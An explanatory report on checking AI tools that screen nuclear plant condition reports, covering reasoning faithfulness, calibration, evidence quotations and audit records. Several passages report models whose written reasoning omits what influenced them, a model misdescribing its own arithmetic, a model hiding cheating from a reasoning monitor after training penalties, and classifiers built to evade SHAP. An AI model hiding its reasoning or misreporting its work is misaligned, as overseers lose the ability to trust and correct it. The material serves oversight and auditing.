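The models' reasoning most often left out the hints that most resemble the contents of real reports. A tool could clear the weeping valve because a supervisor had dismissed the leak, but cite only the drops per minute in its explanation.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A different method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6% and the figure for expert opinions from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition and that the model may have changed. A plant therefore can't assume that any of these figures apply to its own tool.

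By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Plant staff usually read the final answer, so they should find out whether the explanation on their screen is the model's working notes or a summary it wrote afterwards.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't reveal its internal workings. That description is fair, but a plant that wants to predict the tool's next answer mostly needs consistency. A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because a model that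 mentions every hint in the test may still leave out influences that nobody thought to test.

The problem also arises in prompts that researchers have not altered. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different arguments each time. Reasoning models did better but were not entirely faithful. A plant could easily test for this by asking its tool whether a report describes a hazard and, separately, whether the report is harmless. If the tool answers yes both times, at least one of its explanations supports a wrong answer.

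### Changing the record to test a reason

A plant can test the tool's stated reason by editing the report and running the tool again. If the stated reason for clearing a valve is that the leak was small, changing five drops to five litres should change the answer, and changing the contractor's name should not.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", though "max" didn't set the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. They could therefore tell that the names had misled the model without examining its internals.

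Each investigation involved five to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2 in computing fees with an expensive model. Screening one report by hand cost $112 at a plant in EPRI's survey, so a plant could afford to investigate every miss and a good sample of correct decisions. Repeated runs are useful because a language model's answers vary between runs. A tool that always returns the same answer needs only one run per edit, and an edit may change its score without changing its answer.

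An edit can make a report odd, such as one describing five litres a minute going into a drip tray, and the tool may then react to the oddness instead of the flow rate. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several things at once, but they still don't treat their written explanations as ground truth because many are probably incomplete. An edit also shows only that a detail mattered in one report. To learn whether the contractor's name matters generally, the plant would have to swap it in a few dozen reports of different kinds.

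### Influence scores and readable models

Some software automatically makes many small edits to the text and scores each word by its influence on the answer. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a tool estimates a 2% chance of a hazard when its input includes neither "leaking" nor "coolant", 10% with only "leaking", 6% with only "coolant", and 40% with both. Adding "leaking" raises the estimate by 8 points if "coolant" is absent and by 34 if it is present. SHAP averages these and gives "leaking" a score of 21 points. "Coolant" adds either 4 or 30 points, so its score is 17. The two scores add up to 38 points, the whole rise from 2% to 40%.

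These scores are based on the tool's behaviour rather than its own explanation, so they could reveal that a contractor's name was driving the answer. But scores of 21 and 17 don't show that neither word has much effect without the other. A 50-word report has more than a thousand trillion combinations of present and missing words, so the software can try only a sample. Most combinations are also gibberish that no technician would write, and a tool may treat them differently from real reports. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP and a similar method generate. The resulting scores often failed to reveal the bias.

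Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black-box models and use models they can read. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box would be a readable model that could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

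Condition reports are mostly free text, which makes her second point harder to apply. EPRI rates two of the more readable methods, decision trees and logistic regression, as poor choices for corrective action programs, and says logistic regression usually gives the worst accuracy of the methods it compares. Deep neural networks are rated "poor to best", depending on their builders' skill. These ratings rest on anecdotal experience, and the company that prepared EPRI's guide sells AI tools. For language models, Barez and colleagues describe attempts to make the internal workings readable by design, for example by removing most of the connections. Such models perform worse for their size, and would currently have to be impractically large to match ordinary ones.

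A plant can compare a readable model with a black box on its own records by setting both to the same miss rate and counting the reports each one flags. If the readable model flagged 5,000 reports a year and the example tool flagged 3,000, the extra 2,000 would cost $224,000 a year at $112 each. That might be worth paying for a model whose errors an engineer can predict, and the choice would be easy if the difference were only 200 reports.

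### Inspecting the model from the inside

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model as it works, and this has shown that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school.

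Inspecting a model's internals is becoming more important because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. A three-line condition report is simple for such a model to read, so its written reasons may have less to do with its answer than they would on a hard problem.

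*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. One copy of the model is trained to describe the numbers, and another to rebuild them from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Even so, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output.

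Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that tool, then tested it on a harder task. They showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Neither the translations nor two other tools that read internal activity improved the agent's predictions. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but where the detail did cause the behaviour, the link was explicit in only 0.6% of cases. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to hide something, but finding the cause of an ordinary mistake may be harder.

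Anthropic's interpretability team has stopped trying to explain its models completely and now focuses on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. The company monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey describes these tools as useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK's AI Security Institute considers the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood (*Technical primer*, 2026). If the developers of these models don't yet rely mainly on internal inspection, a nuclear plant has little reason to. A plant that buys a closed model through a cloud service usually can't see the model's internal activity anyway.

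### What a 96% score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Among records the tool scores as 96% certain to be harmless, 96% should turn out to be harmless. EPRI's cost rule, which allows a tool to close reports at 96% confidence, assumes the scores are calibrated.

In practice, a model's confidence scores seldom match how often it is right. EPRI attributes this to differences between the records a tool screens and those it was trained on. Another cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Developers usually check for overfitting by looking at a model's accuracy, but EPRI warns that tuning for the highest accuracy can still push scores towards 0% or 100%. The model then makes more mistakes with near certainty, and a gatekeeper closes those records first. Readable models can have the same fault. Naive Bayes, a simple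 method that counts words, treats "leak", "drip" and "gland" as three independent pieces of evidence, although they often appear together because of one leak.

To check calibration, a plant groups records with similar scores and has experts read a random sample from each group without seeing the scores. The results for a hypothetical tool might look like this.

| Confidence that the record is harmless | Records read | Hazards expected | Hazards found | Share actually harmless |
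|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 44 | 78% |
| 96% | 500 | 20 | 45 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.8% |

The scores around 80% are about right, since chance could easily explain four extra hazards. The tool is clearly overconfident at 96%. With EPRI's assumed costs, a plant that closed the reports scored at 96% would expect to break even but lose $12,500 on every 100.

The last row provides almost no evidence about whether the scores are accurate. If a tool's 99.9% scores were exactly right, a sample of 500 records would still contain at least one hazard about 39% of the time. If the tool made five times as many errors as it claimed, the sample would contain no more than one hazard about 29% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a group of records is at least 96% harmless, experts need to read about 75 records and find no hazards. They need to read about 3,000 for 99.9%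 and about 30,000 for 99.99%, which is the threshold the cost rule gives when a wrong closure costs $1 million. The example plant files only 20,000 records a year.

EPRI notes that plants have very few events serious enough to report to the regulator, which makes it difficult to train a tool to recognise them. With so few examples, it is also difficult to check whether records the tool scores as 90% likely to describe such an event do so 90% of the time.

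A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. At the example plant, where 2% of records describe hazards, a program that gave every record a 98% chance of being harmless would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which records described hazards. A tool can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about one type of record. Suppose it gives 500 records a 96% chance of being harmless, and 20 of them describe hazards, as the score predicts. If 400 of the records concern paperwork and none of those describe hazards, all 20 hazards are among the other 100, which concern safety equipment. Only 80% of the safety equipment records are then harmless, not 96%.

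If a plant finds that classifications scored at 96% confidence are correct 91% of the time, it can correct the scores with a conversion table, which will work as long as the mix of records stays the same. It can instead use the scores only to rank records and set the threshold from known hazards, as conformal risk control does. This works even if the scores are not accurate probabilities.

EPRI also warns that most plant databases have nowhere to store uncertainty, so a prediction that a report has a 70% chance of describing an equipment problem is recorded as "yes". Someone reading the record months later can't tell it from an engineer's considered judgment. EPRI recommends at least marking such entries as automated and, if the plant can afford the software changes, displaying the score beside them.

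### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can also give a confidence figure when asked. It generates the figure the same way as the rest of its text, although the figure looks like a measured probability.

The Ontario study's scored prompt flagged condition reports at a threshold of 70 out of 100. At the rates the researchers reported, about 7,500 of the 28,300 flagged reports in the full sample, or 27%, would have been safety-related, compared with only about 3% of the reports below the threshold. The score was therefore useful for sorting reports, but a manager who took a score of 70 to mean a 70% chance that a report was safety-related would have greatly overestimated that chance.

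Other evidence is mixed and mostly concerns older models. Kadavath and colleagues, whose work Young cites, found that language models can predict to a significant degree whether they will answer a question correctly. GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after its initial training but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Tian and colleagues found that same year that the confidence figures several such assistants wrote in their answers were often better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found these written figures overconfident, mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. If a tool answers only 90%, 95% or 100%, a plant has almost no way to choose a threshold between 99% and 99.9%.

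Asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers gives a finer-grained confidence score. But this score measures only consistency, so a hazard that the tool misses in all 30 of 30 runs would get the most reassuring score possible.

### What explanations are good for

An explanation is more useful for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. If the tool places a valve on a drain line and the report places it on a cooling pump, the reviewer can spot the error in seconds. If the explanation agrees with the report, the reviewer has ruled out only that error. The reviewer should still ask what the pump is for, even if the explanation is fluent and accurate about the drip rate.

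Explanations can also speed up review of the 3,000 flagged records, because a reviewer who knows that the phrase "standby cooling pump" triggered the flag can go straight to it. They save no time on the 17,000 unflagged records unless somebody reads those too. To guard against automation bias, reviewers should still record their own judgment before they open the explanation, although this reduces the time saved.

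A model's explanations may be most useful for improving the tool's instructions. Suppose engineers read the explanations for 100 false alarms and find that 40 mention a safety procedure that the technician had merely followed. The instructions probably define a hazard too loosely, and a sentence excluding routine mentions of procedures might fix the problem. The explanations could misrepresent why the model flagged those records, so the engineers should treat the pattern as a guess, change the wording, and measure misses and false alarms again on records they haven't used before.

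A plant should be careful about rewarding a tool for explanations that reviewers like. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A supplier that retrains its screening tool on reviewers' ratings of its explanations could make the explanations more convincing without reducing the number of hazards the tool misses.

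## What record lets someone else check the result?

A plant can make a screening decision easier to check by storing the passages behind it, the criterion each passage should meet, and the rules that turned the findings into a decision. A short program can then confirm that the passages exist and that the rules give the recorded answer, but not that the model interpreted the passages correctly. If the tool didn't flag the record, there may be no passage to check.

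### Answers that come with evidence

Most programs return an answer and give the user no way to tell whether a bug has corrupted it. A certifying algorithm also returns evidence, called a witness, which a second, much simpler program checks against the original data. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports more than 100 known examples.

An algorithm might test whether every point in a network can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. A bare "yes" or "no" would not convince a sceptic, so the algorithm also returns evidence. If the answer is yes, it returns the colouring, and the checker looks at each line in turn. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. If one corner of a triangle is red and the next is green, the third is joined to both and must have the same colour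 as one of them.

The user doesn't have to trust or understand the program that found the evidence, which would help a plant that uses a black-box tool. The checker can also be much shorter than the program it checks. In one software library, a program that finds the largest possible set of pairs in a network has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26.

A complete log of the computation would not be enough to let someone else check the result. They could confirm that the program took the logged steps, but to show that those steps lead to the right answer, they would have to prove the whole program correct. A language model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence, because it may not describe the steps the model took. Evidence also doesn't help if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem, as when an engineer has to reread the whole condition report to verify a decision.

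Engineers have no agreed way to prove that a leak is a hazard, as mathematicians do for proving that a network can't be coloured. But parts of that judgment can be checked exactly, such as whether certain words appear in a report or whether a valve is on a list. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that audit medical records, separates exact checks from judgment. It uses a program to check whatever can be looked up in the system's log or the policy documents, and a language model to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

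### A trace for one condition report

Suppose a technician files this report: "Gland weeping on suction valve CV-114, standby cooling pump B, about five drops a minute. Drip tray fitted. Repacked in March for same leak."

To get more than a single answer it can't check, the plant can split its definition of a hazard into four questions and have a model answer each one "yes", "no" or "unclear" for a report. For every "yes", the model must copy out the words that support it. A program then searches the report for those words and looks up the report's valve number in the plant's list of safety equipment. If the search or the lookup fails, the program changes the answer to "unclear".

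Fixed rules turn the answers into a decision:

1. Flag the report if it describes a danger to people, or a defect that affects safety equipment or has returned after a repair.
2. Otherwise, send the report to a person if any answer is "unclear".
3. Otherwise, leave it unflagged.

The finished trace looks like this.

| Question | Answer | Words quoted | Program's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report describe a defect? | Yes | "Gland weeping on suction valve CV-114" | Found in the report |
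| Does it concern safety equipment? | Yes | "CV-114" | Found in the report and on the list |
| Has the defect returned after a repair? | Yes | "Repacked in March for same leak" | Found in the report |
| Does it describe a danger to people? | No | None | Nothing to look for |
| **Decision** | **Flagged** | | Rule 1 gives this result |

If the report had said only "gland weeping on cooling pump valve", the program would have had no number to look up. The second answer would have been "unclear", and rule 2 would have sent the report to a person.

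*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system for checking medical bills in which a language model's finding for or against a charge counts only if a valid passage accompanies it. If the model gives no valid passage or returns no assessment, the program marks the basis for the decision as incomplete, a label the model itself can't assign. The whole case takes the most severe result among its parts, so a well-supported charge can't hide an unsupported one.

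An "unclear" answer can mean that facts are missing or that the criteria don't settle the case. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can decide which hospital events meet Minnesota's 29 categories of reportable harm. A model should answer "uncertain" only when the law and its guidance leave the question open, and should ask for more information when facts are missing. A plant could likewise ask the technician for a missing valve number, and ask whoever maintains the criteria to settle a dispute over whether a slow weep counts as a defect.

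Every uncertain case adds reading time. If one in 20 of the example plant's 17,000 unflagged records were marked "unclear" instead, people would have another 850 to read. At $112 each, that would cost about $95,000 a year.

### What a program can check

For the gland report, a program can confirm that the model answered all four questions, that the quotations are genuine, that CV-114 is on the list and that the rules lead to a flag. The program derives the decision from the answers, so the trace shows the real basis for that last step. The contractor's name can't influence the rules, but it might still influence whether the model calls the weeping gland a defect.

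The trace still relies on the model's interpretation that a weeping gland is a defect, that "same leak" means the March repair didn't last, and that nothing in the report describes a danger to people. It also relies on the people who wrote the criteria and the equipment list, and on the technician. If the leaking valve was really CV-141, every check would pass and the trace would still be wrong.

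McConnell and colleagues describe casting out nines, an old test for multiplication with a similar limit. To check that 12 × 13 = 156, add the digits of each number until one digit remains. The factors reduce to 3 and 4. Their product is 12, which reduces to 3, as does 156. A mismatch would prove the answer wrong, but some wrong answers, such as 165, also match.

A program can search the report for the words the model quotes. If they are missing, the model has made an error, but finding them doesn't prove that the model read the report correctly. If a report says "Gland dry today, was weeping last week", the model could quote "weeping last week" as evidence of a current leak, and the quotation would pass the check. Displaying the whole sentence beside the quotation makes this mistake easy for a reviewer to spot.

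The plant also has to decide how closely a quotation must match the original record. Developers often ignore capitals and punctuation because models change them when copying. But if a program ignores all punctuation, "15 litres" matches a report that says "1.5 litres". Some checks also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, so "valve ... leaking" would match "valve not leaking". For engineering records, it is safer to keep decimal points, forbid ellipses and send near-matches to a person.

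The program that checks quotations should search the technician's original text. The software might summarise a long report before passing it to the model, and a quotation could then match the summary even though the technician never wrote it. McConnell and colleagues give a similar example of a checker for a sorting program. The checker needs the original list as well as the sorted one, because the program might have dropped half the items and still returned a list that is in order.

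### How often quotations fall short

Models can invent the passages they are supposed to copy, but a program can catch every invented passage by checking whether it appears in the source. *SEER* (2025) tested how well models extract passages that express emotion from a text. For the three worst small models on one of its tasks, 12% to 16% of the returned passages did not appear in the source.

A genuine quotation that supports only part of a claim is harder to catch than an invented one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured both problems in medicine. They gave 14 language models 222 questions and sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quotations existed, and another language model judged whether they supported the whole claim. These are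 the results for four of the models.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims with full support from their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims with genuine quotations, only two had no support from the quotation, but 399 had only partial support. Most of those 399 included a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the starting week.

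The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the source material. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Claude had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up, but a reviewer who has only the quotation can't tell which happened. For example, if a tool wrote that CV-114 had "a recurring leak that could disable the pump" and quoted "Repacked in March for same leak", the quotation would support the recurrence but not the threat to the pump.

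Longer claims were less likely to have full support, and most models improved when prompted to quote evidence for every point. Both findings favour short questions like those in the gland trace, because a "yes" to one narrow question leaves less room for extra details. Zhang and colleagues tested free-form medical answers, so a plant would have to measure the benefit on its own reports. It might also see worse results, because they wrote their questions so that the guidelines contained the answers, and a three-line condition report may not contain the answer to the question asked.

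A plant could use a second model to judge whether each quotation supports its claim, as Zhang and colleagues did. They checked their judge against two of the researchers, who each labelled 70 cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement was 0.86 with one researcher and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the researchers' agreement with each other. Two other models agreed less with this judge over the full set of claims, at 0.79 and 0.65. The choice of judge therefore affects the result, and a plant that uses a model as the judge should have people check a sample of its verdicts.

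### Why an unflagged record is harder to check

A quotation can show that a report mentions a leak, but not that the report contains no hazards. Certifying algorithms can prove something much narrower, that an exact string of letters doesn't occur. For example, "leak" could start at only four places in "weeping", and the letters there are w, e, e and p, so "leak" doesn't occur. A program can check a whole report this way for every word on a list. But the check can't rule out a hazard, because "weeping" also means that something is leaking, and nobody can list every way a technician might describe a hazard.

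Suppose another report says "Moisture under CV-114, wiped up." The model treats the moisture as condensation and outputs "no" for the questions about a defect, an earlier repair and danger to people. The valve is on the safety list, but the rules don't flag a report without a defect. If the gland was leaking, the tool has missed a hazard even though its trace passes every check.

A trace of an unflagged record can still rule out some simpler failures, such as a skipped question. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for unsafe commands in engineered systems and has this check built in. For each command, the program creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe, such as coming too late. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a question, although it can still answer one wrongly.

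The trace can also show whether the model received the whole report. Software often cuts long documents to fit a limit. CliniCARE-Bench, for instance, cuts each result from a system's tools to 12,000 characters before grading. If a plant's software did this to a long inspection report, a defect described near the end would never reach the model. A reviewer could detect the cut if the trace recorded how many pages and characters the model received, by comparing those counts with the original. Matching counts would not prove that the model analyzed every page properly.

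Splitting a long report into parts avoids truncating it but can separate evidence that needs to be read together. The plant can count a criterion as met if any part meets it, and must get a "no" from every part before closing the report. That works when one part contains all the evidence for a criterion. But if page 3 says that a pump is leaking and page 40, in a different part, says that its backup is out of service, no single part describes the loss of both pumps.

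A plant can make each "no" easier to check by having the model quote the passage that came closest to a "yes" and explain why it fell short. For the second report, the trace would contain "Moisture under CV-114" and the word "condensation", and an engineer might question the "no" at once. After somebody finds a miss, the plant can also search its other traces for "moisture", "damp" and similar words, and have people reread the matching reports.

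The trace doesn't replace an audit of randomly chosen unflagged records. If nobody opens the trace, nobody will see the doubtful passage in it, and the model may fail to quote the passage that mattered. Auditors should read the full report before the trace so that the trace doesn't sway them. They need as large a sample as they would without it.

### How recent hazard tools link to their sources

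Several recent systems for hazard analysis are described as traceable, but they attach different things to their output. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, which generates hypothetical accident scenarios for analysts to consider. Given an outcome, such as an emergency landing, a small language model produces a list of contributing factors and a short narrative. HaGen then links the scenario to the most similar reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

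The link to these reports shows only that something similar has happened. The scenario didn't come from them, because the researchers had kept them out of the model's prompts and extra training. In the configuration the researchers chose, on average about 46% of the factors listed in either a scenario or its closest real report appeared in both. HaGen also adds a plausibility score, based on whether each combination of causes has occurred with that outcome at least once. The score isn't a probability, because a combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a hundred times.

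About 13% of HaGen's outputs were invalid, with errors such as a missing field or the wrong outcome. In a second version, another algorithm chose the factors and the model wrote only the text around them. This eliminated the invalid outputs and made the narratives more consistent. Fixed rules would similarly protect a screening tool against malformed answers, but not against wrong ones.

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for planning hazardous work at US Department of Energy sites. A planner submits a work plan, and the system retrieves similar past events from 65,107 documents, then writes a report on the risks and any missing safeguards. In a test with five work plans, 92% of the first five documents retrieved for each plan were relevant, but they made up only 24% of the relevant documents the researchers had identified.

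That 24% is close to the most a list of five could have achieved. The figures imply about 19 relevant documents per plan, so even a perfect list of five could have included only about 26% of them. A planner who stopped at five would still have missed most of the relevant history. The true share may be lower than 24%, because the researchers counted only documents that at least one of their six search methods had ranked in its top ten.

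GPT-4 rated 20 of the generated reports, giving them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. Das and colleagues conclude that retrieving past events effectively prevents unsupported claims. But they describe GPT-4 comparing each report with the work plan and don't mention checking it against the past events, so the perfect accuracy score doesn't show that the cited events support the report.

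Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a fuller record for medical devices. Each hazard that a model suggests comes with its source documents and their versions, the reasoning, any assumptions, warnings about weak evidence, the reviewer's decision and a history of changes. In their example, the hazard is that a drug pump may be slow to warn that its tube is blocked. The record includes the assumption that clinical staff rely on the alarm to notice the blockage, so an expert can confirm or reject that assumption.

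If the manufacturer revises the alarm's requirements, these links also let the software find every hazard that depends on them and send it back for review. Similarly, a nuclear plant that tightens a screening criterion could find the closed reports whose traces used the old wording and review them again. Gangopadhyay and colleagues say that their automatic checks "cannot prove correctness". They have proposed a comparison with plain prompting and simple document retrieval but have not yet run it.

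*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool that has engineers check the model's work before it finishes. The tool first turns a short description of a system into a list of requirements, which an engineer corrects. The model then suggests hazards in a fixed format, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. Finally, the tool suggests ratings for each hazard's severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level from them. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the ratings are a matter of judgment.

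SafeTRANS's abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a test of a structured process for identifying hazards on one limited manufacturing case. The process produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took experts less time than a traditional workshop. The list was less complete than the experts' own work, so engineers who review only the suggested hazards could miss some that a workshop would have found.

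None of these four projects reports how often a cited source fails to support the statement attached to it. The medical results from Zhang and colleagues are therefore a better guide to that risk, even though medicine is further from engineering.

### What to store for each decision

If an inspector asks in 2030 why the plant closed a particular report, the plant needs to know how its tool worked when it closed the report. EPRI recommends keeping enough information to reconstruct the system's exact state at that time. The first five rows of this table follow EPRI's list, and the others cover the additional information to keep when the tool uses a language model.

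| What to store | For the gland report |
|---|---|
| Input | The technician's text as the tool received it |
| Model version | The exact release, or a saved copy if the plant runs the model itself |
| Threshold | The score that triggers a flag, if the tool uses one |
| Labels | The answers and decisions available at the time |
| System configuration | The versions of the questions, rules and equipment list in use |
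| Prompt | Every instruction the model received, word for word |
| Retrieved documents | The March repair order, if the model saw it |
| Reply and settings | The model's full reply, and settings such as how much randomness it used |

The prompt belongs in the record because the Ontario tests of GPT-4 showed that it can change the result as much as a threshold can. Saving the original input also makes future testing easier, because the plant won't have to reconstruct what staff knew at the time, as Utility G's team had to.

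If a system can't record all this, EPRI suggests a change document that explains what the plant changed, why, and what effect it expects. At minimum, EPRI wants the plant to keep the software's source code history, though reconstructing a decision from that would take a lot of work. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. Even at 100 kilobytes per decision, the example plant's 20,000 records would need only about two gigabytes a year.

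Some systems save space and protect private information by storing a hash of a text instead of the text itself. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the text. Tetteh and colleagues' tool logs hashes of every prompt and reply by default, along with the model, time and settings. An auditor who has a copy of the prompt can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. But nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash, so a plant should store the full text securely too.

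Even with a complete record, running the model again may give a different answer. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model, or a search may return different documents because the plant has added some since. Word choice in many models is also partly random. Removing that randomness helps, but a busy server may group the calculations differently from one run to the next, and the resulting small rounding differences can still change an answer. In an early result from Tetteh and colleagues, coverage of the safety principles they were looking for appeared to jump to full, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness removed.

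A different answer on a rerun is a good reason for a person to read the report, but it doesn't show that the original answer was wrong. The plant should keep the original reply and never overwrite it.

Someone can check the evidence without the model. In *ModelEquivBench* (2026), which tests mathematical models written by AI, one program gathers evidence for each finding, and a separate program recomputes the result from that evidence without relying on anything a language model wrote. Another person can repeat the check without paying to run the language model again. An inspector can also check the gland report long after the supplier has withdrawn the model, by finding "Repacked in March for same leak" in the technician's text, looking up CV-114 on the old equipment list and applying the old rules.
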